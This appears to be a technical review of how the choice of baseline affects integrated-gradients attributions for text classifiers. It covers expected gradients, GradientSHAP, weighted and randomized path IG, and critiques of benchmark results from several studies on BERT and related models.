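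where E is the average over x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This equals the average of IG over all the baselines in D. They use the training data as D.

Combining the averages over baselines and over α into one gives an estimator that takes little computation. For each of k samples, we draw a baseline and an α, compute the gradient at the corresponding blend of baseline and input, and multiply it by the difference between input and baseline. We then average the k results. This takes k gradients, however many different baselines we draw, whereas ordinary IG with 100 steps from each of 50 baselines would take 5,000.

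Since every IG explanation satisfies completeness for its own baseline, the average satisfies it for the average baseline output:

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

This holds exactly for the full expectation but only roughly for a finite sample. In the product example, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally likely, a single sample for x₁ is either 6α or 1 + 2α, so it can be anything from 0 to 6, while the correct value is 2.5. The standard deviation is 1.38, so 100 samples leave a standard error of 0.14, and reducing that to 1 per cent of the correct value takes about 3,000 samples.

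In that example, 87 per cent of the variance comes from the random α and only 13 per cent from the difference between the two baselines. Spreading the α values evenly along the path and drawing only the baselines at random therefore reduces the standard error, to 0.08 with 100 samples, without extra computation. The proportions will be different in a real network, but the even spacing is easy to add.

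The Distill article also found that expected gradients converges more slowly than IG with the same number of samples, and used 500 samples for its pictures. Erion and colleagues used 100 for theirs. They designed the method to penalise a model for undesirable attributions during training, and report that a single sample can be enough, but only in that setting. The errors of single samples average out over thousands of training steps, which doesn't happen when someone explains one review.

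Erion and colleagues' evidence that expected gradients explains models better than IG comes from artificial tables with correlated features. Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 scores from tests that remove or keep the top-ranked features, usually by about 2 per cent. It scored 3.731 against 3.667 on one test, and its largest relative gain was 0.880 against 0.822. They give a p-value of 0.000072, the chance of at least 17 heads in 18 coin tosses. But the 18 scores come from variations of one test on the same kind of data, so, unlike coin tosses, they aren't independent. The tests also fill in removed features with means, resampled values or imputed values, which come from the data, like the baselines of expected gradients.

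An average can hide large differences between the attributions from different baselines. Suppose that "decent" adds 0.5 to a linear classifier's logit, "great" adds 2 and "dull" subtracts 1. Then "decent" has an attribution of −1.5 compared with "great" and +1.5 compared with "dull", and the average is zero. Zero is correct for "decent" compared with both words together, but a reader would probably conclude that the classifier ignored the word. Reporting the spread of the attributions along with their average would prevent this.

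### How GradientSHAP relates

Captum calls its version of expected gradients GradientSHAP, and many people encounter the method under that name. SHAP methods are based on Shapley values and also compare an input with a background distribution. Like the estimator above, GradientSHAP draws random baselines and random points on the paths. Captum can also add noise to the input.

Averaging IG over several baselines doesn't generally produce Shapley values. Deng and colleagues show that Shapley values divide a product equally among its features, regardless of their exponents. With a baseline of zero, x₁ receives half the value of the term x₁²x₂ under Shapley and two-thirds under IG, and averaging over baselines doesn't remove that difference.

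GradientSHAP estimates expected gradients when the user supplies a varied set of baselines. If the user supplies only a row of PAD tokens, every path starts at the same place, and GradientSHAP estimates ordinary IG from random points along the path rather than evenly spaced ones. Without added noise, its scores then differ from those of IG only because of sampling error. A benchmark that ranks GradientSHAP below IG is therefore hard to interpret unless it states both the baselines and the number of samples.

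### What to sample for text

Sampling baselines is straightforward for images because every training image can be scaled to the same size and each pixel blended with the one in the same place. Text is harder because using another sentence as the baseline pairs unrelated words. Sanyal and Ren describe how IG blends each word's embedding with a baseline embedding for that word, one position at a time.

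If the review is "the film is not good" and the sampled baseline is "a truly great comic performance", the path from baseline to review turns "great" into "is" and "comic" into "not". This removes a strong positive word from the third position, so "is" gets a large negative attribution. Other samples pair "is" with other words, and over many samples the average attribution for "is" approaches its effect relative to a typical third word. These accidental pairings mostly add variance, so averaging over sampled sentences takes more samples than averaging over a smoother distribution.

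Length is a more serious problem. The attention mask has to stay fixed along the path, so a baseline must fill exactly the positions that the input fills. There are three ways to make a 12-word sentence fit a 5-word input or the other way round, and each changes the distribution:

- Cutting long samples removes their ends, where a reviewer often gives the verdict.
- Filling up short samples with PAD brings back the visible padding that the model never learned to read.
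- Using only samples of the right length compares short reviews with other short reviews, which may be more one-sided than reviews in general.

If the input is a question and a passage, the boundary between them has to match too. Otherwise a separator token turns into an ordinary word in the middle of the text.

Drawing a random token for each position avoids the length problem, because the number of draws can match the length of the input. Tokens can be drawn uniformly or by frequency, the same choice as for the mean embedding. The resulting baseline is incoherent, so it is less natural than a real sentence. Real sentences have a smaller advantage along the rest of the path, because a blend of two unrelated sentences isn't grammatical either.

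Sampling tokens independently also loses the correlations between words, as in the last row of the table for x₁ × x₂, where all four combinations were equally likely and the covariance was zero. Sampled sentences keep these correlations, so "not" and "good" appear together in the baselines about as often as they do in the data. Both kinds of sample largely avoid the problem that a token gets zero attribution whenever it matches a fixed baseline. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of the sampled tokens, an input "the" matches the baseline in only 5 per cent of the samples and gets zero attribution only in those.

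*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the text grammatical by sampling only parts of it. Its example is a prompt that introduces Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and leaves the model to list his personal interests. The user marks the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as features and supplies alternatives for each, such as common first names for "Dave". Miglani, Yang and colleagues advise against treating every token as a feature, because replacing only "Palm" would produce a Florida city that doesn't exist. They also suggest grouping highly correlated features, such as the city and state, and changing them together.

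Captum offers these lists of alternatives for methods that replace features, not for IG. With Shapley values, "Dave" had an attribution of 0.47 for "golfing" and −0.45 for "cooking", which Miglani and colleagues present as a possible gender bias. This finding depends on which alternatives are listed. If they were all men's names, anything the model inferred from the name's gender would largely drop out, leaving what distinguishes "Dave" from "Peter" or "Ahmed".

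The same idea works with IG if the alternatives have as many tokens as the original, but "Seattle" and "Palm Coast" may have different token counts. IG isn't necessary when only one slot changes. By completeness, the slot's total attribution is the output for the original text minus the average output for the texts with replacements, which can be computed with a few runs of the model and no gradients.

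### Noise around the input

A third option is to sample baselines from an independent Gaussian centred on the input, which Deng and colleagues call a common choice. Each baseline is then the input with a little noise added, which avoids every problem with length and pairing. For IG, however, this choice has a serious flaw that follows from the formula for expected gradients.

Suppose the model is linear and feature i has the coefficient wᵢ. A baseline that adds noise εᵢ to the feature gives it an attribution of −εᵢwᵢ. The noise is positive as often as negative, so the average is zero for every feature, however large its coefficient. The same happens with x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), where both variables get zero on average. For small noise with variance σ² and a smooth model, the attribution of feature i is approximately

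−½ σ² × ∂²F/∂xᵢ²

When the baselines are the input plus weak noise, the averaged attribution for a feature measures how sharply the output curves rather than how much the feature contributes. Stronger noise can move the baselines far enough from the input for the output to fall, and the attributions then explain more of the prediction. But the explanation depends on the noise level the user chooses.

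The Distill article compares this version with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. In the variant that multiplies by the input, SmoothGrad multiplies each gradient by the whole noisy input, while expected gradients multiplies it by the noise alone. SmoothGrad's scores therefore don't cancel out in a linear model. Because of this difference, one method's good reputation doesn't carry over to the other, even though their formulas are similar.

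Even for images, which baseline distribution does best depends partly on the test. The Distill article compared several distributions on an image classifier by removing the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 images. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. When the test instead removed a whole region around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise.

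### Giving some baselines more weight

Expected gradients weights all sampled baselines equally, so a bad baseline counts as much as a good one. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, give each baseline a weight that depends on the input. They run IG from each of 5 to 10 baselines, rank the pixels by each set of attributions and count how many top-ranked pixels they have to mask to halve the model's output. A baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count, so two baselines with counts of 100 and 300 would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

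The method was tested on six image classifiers with pictures from ImageNet and COCO, two large photograph collections, and not on text. The main measure removes top-ranked pixels and averages the classifier's remaining confidence, so lower is better. It improved by about a quarter to a third over expected gradients, for example from 0.045 to 0.029 on ResNet50. Part of this improvement is almost guaranteed, because the weights are larger for attributions that do well when their top-ranked pixels are masked, and the measure uses the same kind of masking.

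A second measure avoids this circularity by comparing the top-ranked pixels with the object's outline, which the weights don't use. Mean scores on this measure improved by 7 to 17 per cent. This gain is more informative, but it shows only that the attributions better match what people regard as the object, and a classifier may have used the background.

Tran and colleagues also prove that their weighted average has a lower variance than an equally weighted one. The proof assumes that each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that baseline's attributions. But the method sets the weights by D, and the paper doesn't show that D rises with the variance, so the theorem doesn't cover the method as implemented.

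If the baseline weights vary by input, completeness still holds, but the reference output changes from one input to the next. For two baselines with outputs of 0.1 and 0.5, equal weights give a reference of 0.3 for every input. If one input has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and another has the reverse, their references are 0.2 and 0.4, so their attribution totals are not comparable.

On text, the weights would also be coarse. Removing one or two words from a ten-word review may be enough to halve the probability, so D would be 1 or 2 for most baselines. Computing D requires a neutral value to replace the masked features, which for text would be PAD, MASK or something similar. The weights would therefore depend on the same choice they were meant to make less important.

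### Keeping the best of many baselines

Randomized Path-Integration (RPI) also starts from many random baselines, but it doesn't average them. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*, compute one attribution map per baseline, score each map with the evaluation metric and keep the best. They normally use 24 baselines with 30 steps each, which takes 720 gradients per explanation.

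RPI also differs from IG by blending attention scores from the last layer instead of word embeddings, and by multiplying each gradient by the blended score. Attention scores determine how strongly each position draws on the others. Each baseline mixes the real attention scores with Gaussian noise in random proportions, from almost no noise to almost all noise.

Barkan and colleagues report results for different numbers of baselines, using a fine-tuned BERT model on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The table also includes results for IG and Enguehard's sequential IG, each with one fixed baseline.

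| Method | Baselines tried | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPI | 1 | 0.254 | −0.885 | 0.239 |
| RPI | 2 | 0.097 | −1.270 | 0.342 |
| RPI | 4 | 0.020 | −1.725 | 0.447 |
| RPI | 24 | −0.019 | −2.675 | 0.622 |
| IG | 1 | 0.183 | −1.117 | 0.278 |
| Sequential IG | 1 | 0.157 | −1.524 | 0.353 |
| IG with RPI's random baselines and selection | 24 | −0.017 | −2.703 | 0.614 |

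With a single baseline, RPI is worse than ordinary IG on all three measures. Trying more baselines doesn't change how RPI makes each map, so the whole rise in comprehensiveness from 0.239 to 0.622 comes from keeping the best map. With the same 24 tries, IG's comprehensiveness rises from 0.278 to 0.614, nearly matching RPI without using attention scores.

Selecting the best-scoring map can raise scores even when the maps contain no information. Suppose one word decides the prediction, and the metric removes the top 20 per cent of the words, as in Enguehard's protocol. A random ranking has a 20 per cent chance of placing the decisive word among them. With 24 random rankings, the chance that at least one places it there is 1 − 0.8²⁴, or 99.5 per cent. Barkan and colleagues don't report a comparison with selection among random rankings, so their scores don't show how much the gradients add to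 the search.

Trying many rankings and testing each on the model is a legitimate way to look for influential words, but the score that guided the search can't also be evidence that the explanation is good. The search also leaves the user with several explanations of one prediction. Barkan and colleagues show sentences for which sufficiency and comprehensiveness select maps with different top words, and they consider this flexibility an advantage.

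The selection didn't always outperform other methods, either. On news articles with BERT, DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the layers, had a comprehensiveness of 0.445, against 0.231 for RPI. On film-review sentences with the 7-billion-parameter generative model Llama 2, RPI scored 0.069, the same as asking an instruction-tuned version of the model to rank the words by importance.

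The random baselines in the IG version raise a further problem because the noise goes into the embeddings. At the highest noise level, the formula gives a vector of 768 standard normal numbers, with a length of about 28, while BERT's word embeddings have lengths of about 1 to 1.5. If the code uses the formula without rescaling, the noise outweighs the word along the first 96 per cent of the path, and the word outweighs the noise in only the last 2 of 30 evenly spaced steps. Zero baselines cause a similar difficulty at the start of the path, where the output can change sharply.

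### From choosing a baseline to choosing a distribution

Erion and colleagues say that expected gradients avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline, while the Distill article raises the possibility that using a distribution only postpones the problem. For text, the second view is closer to the truth. Averaging removes accidents of a single baseline, such as a word that happens to equal it, but not anything the baselines have in common, however many there are.

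Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a comment a toxicity of 0.3. With Liu and Avci's training comments as baselines, the comment's words have a total attribution of about +0.2. A moderator might instead sample baselines from comments that users have reported, and if half of those are toxic, the total is −0.2. More samples would only make each total more precise.

*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* argues that constant, averaged and blurred baselines for images all bring in assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that don't match the model's behaviour. It instead computes a baseline for each input by perturbing that input. This makes the baseline depend on the model, as Tan's maximum-entropy search does, but the user must still choose a rule for perturbing the input.

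Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the question an explanation is meant to answer should determine the background distribution. People often use the full training sample, a random subset of it or a few cluster centres because these seem representative or save computation. Hentschel objects that neither reason relates to the explanation's purpose. To explain why a model gives a particular output rather than its unconditional prediction, the paper proposes a localised version of the observed data distribution.

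In June 2026, a month before that paper, Hentschel proposed a related approach for IG, which takes the expectation over baselines with neutral predictions. If every baseline has the same output c, the attributions from each one sum to F(x) − c, so the average doesn't mix explanations with different totals, as it does when the model makes confident predictions on some baselines. Izzo and colleagues pointed out that there are infinitely many neutral inputs, and averaging over many of them avoids having to choose one.

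Averaging over several baselines still requires a choice of weights. Suppose a model computes x₁ × x₂ and an output of 0 is neutral. Then every point with x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0 is neutral, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). If these two baselines have equal weight, the attributions for the input (2, 3) are 2.75 and 3.25. If (1, 0) has 80 per cent of the weight, they are 2 and 4. Both pairs sum to 6, so neutrality determines the total but not how it is divided between the variables. The weights can be based on the distribution of the data, which is a better reason for choosing them than convenience if the analyst wants to compare a text with real texts.

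For a sentiment classifier, the neutral baselines would be reviews with a probability near 0.5. A single review like "superb acting, dreadful plot" is a poor baseline because its words carry strong signals, but averaging over thousands of neutral reviews would dilute "superb" and "dreadful". Words typical of neutral reviews would remain, probably including "but", since it often connects praise and complaint in mixed reviews. Words in an enthusiastic review would then get part of their attribution from appearing where a mixed review might have had a "but".

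## How strongly do attributions depend on the baseline?

Three studies ran IG on text models with several fixed baselines and scored the resulting attributions. In the 2021 and 2023 studies, the choice of baseline affected the scores a lot, sometimes more than the choice of attribution method did. In the 2025 study, which used a different model, the choice of baseline had a small effect, and the MASK baseline, which had scored best in the earlier studies, scored worst.

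### Planted words in BERT

In 2021, Bastings and colleagues planted made-up tokens in text and checked whether attribution methods ranked them first. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on three datasets: SST2, which contains film-review sentences averaging 20 tokens; IMDB, which contains whole reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of which are toxic.

They tried three rules on each of three datasets, with a separate model for each of the nine tests. The rules were the single token, the ordered pair and "token in context", in which the label token counts only if another planted token is also in the text.

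The table shows the precision of IG on logits with 100 steps. Precision is the share of planted tokens that IG ranked in the top one or two places. The last column is the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient vector at each token and needs no baseline.

| Dataset | Planted rule | Zero | MASK | PAD | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Single token | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
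| SST2 | Token in context | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| SST2 | Ordered pair | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| IMDB | Single token | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | Token in context | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| IMDB | Ordered pair | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Toxic comments | Single token | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Toxic comments | Token in context | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Toxic comments | Ordered pair | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

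MASK is best or tied for best in eight of the nine tests, and its average precision across all nine is 0.65, compared with 0.44 for zero and 0.36 for PAD. The exception is the single-token rule on SST2, where PAD does best. On IMDB, the same rule gives 0.28 for PAD and 0.99 for MASK. Testing only this simplest rule on SST2's short sentences would have led to choosing PAD, which comes last in six of the other eight tests.

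The zero baseline may not be entirely comparable with the MASK and PAD baselines. For MASK and PAD, Bastings and colleagues kept BERT's start marker and separators in place. They mention this only for non-zero baselines, so their zero baseline probably replaced the markers as well as the words.

### The right word with the wrong sign

The mean rank of the planted token shows what goes wrong with the zero baseline. On SST2 with a single planted token, its mean rank is 16. A random ranking does better, at 11, even though it puts the planted token first in only 6 per cent of sentences, compared with 29 per cent for IG from zero. (The random figures come from tests on another model, whose tokenizer splits the text slightly differently.)

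These numbers are consistent only if the planted token usually ranks near the bottom when it doesn't rank first. If it ranks first in 29 per cent of sentences and its mean rank is 16, its mean rank in the remaining sentences is (16 − 0.29) / 0.71, or about 22, although the sentences have only about 20 tokens. The same calculation gives a mean rank of 55 for toxic comments and 255 for IMDB, where the random ranks imply average lengths of about 53 and 239 tokens.

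IG with a zero baseline therefore seems to single out the planted token almost every time, but often with the wrong sign. Bastings and colleagues rank tokens by how much they contribute towards the prediction, so a token at the bottom looks like the strongest evidence against that prediction. In these cases, a heat map would colour the planted token strongly, but in the colour for the opposite class.

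On toxic comments with a single planted token, the PAD baseline ranks that token first in only 36 per cent of cases, but its mean rank is 3, slightly better than MASK's 4. A reader who looks at the top few words would do about equally well with either baseline. On IMDB, PAD's mean rank of 120 is no better than chance.

The sign also helps explain why the gradient norm beats every version of IG in eight tests and ties with MASK in the ninth. The norm is never negative, so a token with a large effect can't end up at the bottom of the ranking. When Bastings and colleagues instead averaged the gradient's entries with their signs, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. The norm is good for finding words the model relies on, but it doesn't show which class a word supports.

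### More steps, probabilities and an older network

IG from the zero baseline has the same precision as gradient times input, to two decimal places, in all nine tests, and the mean ranks differ by at most 1. Using 100 or 1,000 steps does not improve on a single gradient. Switching from logits to probabilities also leaves the zero-baseline precision unchanged, as one would expect if normalisation keeps the output nearly constant along most of the path.

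For the other baselines, switching from logits to probabilities matters about as much as the choice of baseline. With the MASK baseline and a single planted token, using probabilities lowers precision from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.69 to about 0.27 on toxic comments. A comparison of baselines can therefore give different results on probabilities than on logits.

Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token, with UNK in place of MASK. On logits, integrated gradients found the single planted token at least 99 per cent of the time with all three baselines. The largest gaps between baselines were on toxic comments with two planted tokens, where zero scored 0.95 under both rules and PAD scored 0.68 and 0.67. Across the nine tests, the gap between the best and worst baseline averaged 0.10 on the LSTM and 0.38 on BERT.

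The best baseline and the best method were different for BERT and the LSTM. On the LSTM, the zero baseline had the highest average precision, at 0.88, ahead of UNK at 0.84 and PAD at 0.82. Its results also differed from those of gradient times input. For example, on IMDB with a token in context, zero scored 0.67 and gradient times input scored 0.35. The gradient norm, which was reliable on BERT, found only about half of the planted tokens on the LSTM under the two-token rules.

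The choice of a stand-in for missing words also affects methods that don't use gradients. LIME replaces random words in many copies of a text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. On BERT, with SST2 and a token in context, LIME reached a precision of 0.88 when it replaced words with UNK and 0.62 when it used MASK. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning includes UNK but not MASK. They didn't report IG with an UNK baseline on BERT, so it is unknown whether UNK would also have beaten MASK for IG.

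Each of these tests used one trained model and was run once, so a difference as small as 0.50 against 0.46 may be chance. Training several copies of each model would show how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the baseline. Bartička's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers* (2023), does this with five copies of each of seven models, and also tests different baselines on English film reviews and Czech news.

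### From PAD to MASK on film reviews

In 2023, Enguehard compared PAD and MASK as baselines without planting anything in the data. He used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), fine-tuned on three collections of film reviews: SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. He ran IG with 50 steps.

He also tested his own sequential IG, which changes one word at a time, and Sanyal and Ren's discretized IG. Discretized IG replaces the straight path from the baseline to a word with a series of points close to the embeddings of real words. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better).

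| Dataset | Model | IG, PAD | IG, MASK | Discretized, PAD | Discretized, MASK | Sequential, PAD | Sequential, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.585 | 0.564 |
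| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.291 | 0.404 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.257 | 0.273 | 0.378 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.153 | 0.223 | 0.318 | 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

Ordinary IG improves in all nine rows, by 0.19 on average. The gains are largest on IMDB, where comprehensiveness for DistilBERT nearly triples. Sufficiency also improves in every row, though only from 0.414 to 0.410 for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes.

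Gradient times input has no baseline, so its scores should be the same in Enguehard's PAD and MASK experiments. Its comprehensiveness differs by at most 0.009 between the two, so the test hardly changed and the gains for IG must come from the attributions.

Log-odds scores also change with the baseline for gradient times input, which doesn't use one. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, the method scores −0.806 in the PAD experiments and −0.438 in the MASK experiments, while its comprehensiveness is identical in both. The likely reason is that the log-odds test replaced the top-ranked words with whichever token was the baseline. Log-odds scores therefore can't be compared between PAD and MASK, but they can still be used to compare methods within each experiment.

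Enguehard describes sequential IG as robust to the choice between PAD and MASK, but the effect isn't negligible for every model. The claim mostly holds on SST2, where switching from PAD to MASK barely changes the score for DistilBERT and BERT but raises RoBERTa's from 0.398 to 0.440. On IMDB, RoBERTa's score rises by 39 per cent, from 0.291 to 0.404. On Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT does worse with MASK, falling from 0.378 to 0.331. The average absolute change is 0.035, less than a fifth of the change for ordinary IG.

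### When the baseline decides which method wins

Discretized IG scores better than ordinary IG on comprehensiveness in all nine rows when both use PAD as the baseline, but worse in all nine when both use MASK. Discretized IG's scores change by only 0.025 on average between the two baselines, so the reversal comes almost entirely from ordinary IG. Enguehard's results therefore suggest that much of ordinary IG's poor performance came from PAD, whereas Sanyal and Ren had presented discretized IG's success as evidence that IG should stay close to real words.

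Sequential IG's lead over ordinary IG is also much smaller with a better baseline. It averages 0.20 when both use PAD and 0.03 when both use MASK, and ordinary IG is ahead in two of the nine MASK rows. With MASK, sequential IG's extra computation therefore brings little improvement on average.

When a comparison changes both the method and the baseline, readers can mistake the baseline's effect for the method's. Sinha Roy and Kundu's 2024 comparison probably has this problem. Their uniform discretized IG picks evenly spaced points on the straight path, moves each to a nearby word and uses MASK as the baseline. They report that it beats ordinary IG on almost all measures, but don't say which baseline they used for ordinary IG.

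Their baseline was probably PAD. For DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, their scores for ordinary IG are −0.424 for log-odds, 0.208 for comprehensiveness and 0.190 for sufficiency, which match Enguehard's PAD scores to three decimal places. Their SST2 scores are also close to his.

| Dataset | Model | Uniform discretized IG from MASK (Sinha Roy and Kundu) | Ordinary IG from MASK (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|---|
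| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.280 | 0.307 |

Ordinary IG from MASK has higher comprehensiveness in all six cases. The two studies didn't use exactly the same texts, most notably on IMDB, where one used about 650 reviews and the other 2,000. Still, if a new path does worse than the straight path from the same baseline, its reported advantage probably comes from MASK.

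### Four baselines on a model of agency

In 2025, Aghababaei and colleagues reached a different result in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Their model, BERTAgent, is a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. Its single score is positive for texts that express agency, negative for texts that express its absence, and zero for neutral texts.

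They compared zero, MASK, PAD and the mean embedding, with 300 steps and the special tokens left in place. They chose the texts so that every length within a range was about equally common:

| Dataset | Texts in the test | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about COVID-19 | 1,600 | 25 to 64 |
| Sentences from IMDB reviews | 1,500 | 1 to 49 |
| Sentences from women's stories of verbal aggression | 1,335 | 5 to 40 |
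| Very short tweets | 300 | 2 to 14 |

Because the score can be negative, the article's versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank tokens by the absolute size of their attributions and measure the absolute change in the output. According to Aghababaei's master's thesis, which has the same title as the article, the tests covered the top 10 to 85 per cent of tokens and deleted tokens instead of replacing them. The tests therefore couldn't favour a baseline by using the same token as a replacement.

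Aghababaei and colleagues call the dependence on the baseline weak. The curves for the four baselines lie close together on every dataset. Zero, PAD and the mean embedding perform about equally well, while MASK has the lowest comprehensiveness throughout and the worst sufficiency, at least when the test keeps only a small share of the tokens. They report that MASK's disadvantage is statistically significant, but with thousands of texts even a small difference can be significant, and they plot the results without giving a table of numbers.

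The sufficiency results are harder to interpret because the test changes more than the words. The code printed in the thesis keeps only the top-ranked tokens. The start marker has an attribution of zero by design, so the code normally deletes it too, although the model bases its score on that position. This affects all four baselines. Comprehensiveness avoids the problem because it deletes the tokens with the largest attributions, which leaves the start marker in place.

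### Why zero won

Zero, PAD and the mean embedding tied on the removal tests, so the choice between them depended on two other measures. The first was the model's output at the baseline, which Aghababaei and colleagues wanted close to zero so that the attributions would add up to the agency score. The zero baseline's output was closest to zero at almost every text length. PAD and the mean embedding did better only between about 10 and 20 tokens, and their outputs were high for long texts. MASK's output was nearly constant but farther from zero than the zero baseline's.

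If the zero and PAD baselines explain this model's predictions equally well, the model's near-zero output on the zero baseline is a good reason to prefer it. That output is not evidence that the zero baseline would identify the important words in another model.

The other measure was the completeness error, divided by the output difference that the attributions should add up to. MASK had the lowest error despite having the worst comprehensiveness. Zero had a slightly higher error, and PAD and the mean embedding had the highest. This measure also penalises any baseline whose output is close to the text's, because the error is then divided by a number near zero.

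The code interpolates only the word vectors and leaves RoBERTa's position vectors in place. This makes the change near the start of the path more gradual, which helps explain why the zero baseline has a low error despite the problems with normalisation. The errors fell little after 300 steps, especially for zero and MASK. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had already settled by 50 steps.

Aghababaei and colleagues then compared ordinary and sequential IG, both from a zero baseline. Sequential IG did better only on comprehensiveness for the very short tweets, and it took about ten times as long (4.66 seconds per text against 0.45). Enguehard's results with MASK also showed little advantage for sequential IG over ordinary IG.

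They also asked three psychologists to judge the highlighted words in 178 texts. The psychologists generally agreed that IG had found the expressions of agency. But all the highlights came from the zero baseline, so their judgements can't show whether another baseline would have done better or worse. The software had edited the attributions before the psychologists saw them, for example by removing words whose attributions had the opposite sign to the text's overall score.

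### Do different baselines pick the same words?

Baselines with similar average scores can still give different explanations. One baseline may do better on half of the texts and another on the other half, and their average curves could still coincide. Even on a single text, two rankings can have the same words in the top 20 per cent, in a different order, and get the same score. The 2025 study therefore shows that the quality of the attributions depends weakly on the baseline, but it doesn't show how often the four baselines highlight the same words.

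To measure this dependence, one can run IG from two baselines on the same texts and compute the rank correlation between the word scores. The correlation is 1 if both baselines rank the words identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. No published study appears to have done this for text, either for BERT-era models or for language models from 2025 and 2026. Recent papers usually choose one baseline and give a reason. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as a neutral default for generative models, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues for MASK based on how its model was trained.

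*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeats a word-removal test on LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models, replacing removed words with padding tokens instead of zero vectors. Its own method still comes first or ties for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. This measures sensitivity to the replacement used in the test, not to the baseline, because the attributions are the same in both versions.

The planted tokens do allow a rough estimate of disagreement for BERT. If the planted token ranks first in 99 per cent of texts with MASK and in 28 per cent with PAD, the two baselines must have different top words in at least 71 per cent of the texts. The same subtraction gives a minimum for every pair in the single-token tests on logits:

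| Baselines compared | SST2 | IMDB | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and MASK | 42% | 40% | 28% |
| Zero and PAD | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| MASK and PAD | 8% | 71% | 33% |

The true rates of disagreement could be much higher, because two baselines with the same precision may succeed on different texts. On the LSTM, by contrast, all three baselines nearly always ranked the planted token first, so they must have agreed on the top word in at least about 98 per cent of texts. These figures apply to texts in which one artificial token determines the label. In an ordinary review, where several words have similar scores, the top word could change more easily with the baseline.

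A simple model shows what a rank correlation would add. Suppose a classifier gives each word a fixed score w · e, where e is the word's embedding, and adds up the scores. If the baseline puts the same vector b in every position, the word's attribution is

w · e − w · b

Changing the baseline adds the same amount to every word's attribution, so the ranking of words never changes and the rank correlation is exactly 1. Such a shift alone can't explain the large changes in BERT's top word, which must involve how the network combines words or responds to points along the path.

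Even in this simple model, changing the baseline can make explanations look quite different. If three words have attributions of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.7, and another baseline adds 0.6 to each, the new attributions are 1.6, 0.8 and −0.1. The order from highest to lowest is the same, but the second word now looks important and the third hardly matters. If the words are ranked by absolute size, as in the 2025 study, the top two change from the first and third to the first and second. A useful measurement would therefore include how often signs change and how much the top words overlap, along with the rank correlation.

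More recent comparisons exist for images, though they also score quality instead of agreement. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 photographs with the image classifier ResNet18. On DiffID, a measure where higher is better, IG scored 0.156 from a black image, 0.272 from the average colour and 0.304 from a blurred copy. The paper's proposed method varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345. Its lead over ordinary IG was 0.189 with a black baseline but only 0.010 with a blurred copy. As with discretized and sequential IG on text, the new method's advantage depended heavily on the baseline given to ordinary IG.

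*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines with another version of IG and found that their effects depended on the image model. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, uniform noise had the highest ISC score of the twelve, at 0.618 (higher is better). On ResNet101, an older convolutional network, it scored 0.455, lower than a black image (0.489) and every other single-colour baseline.

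## Why do the comparisons favour different baselines?

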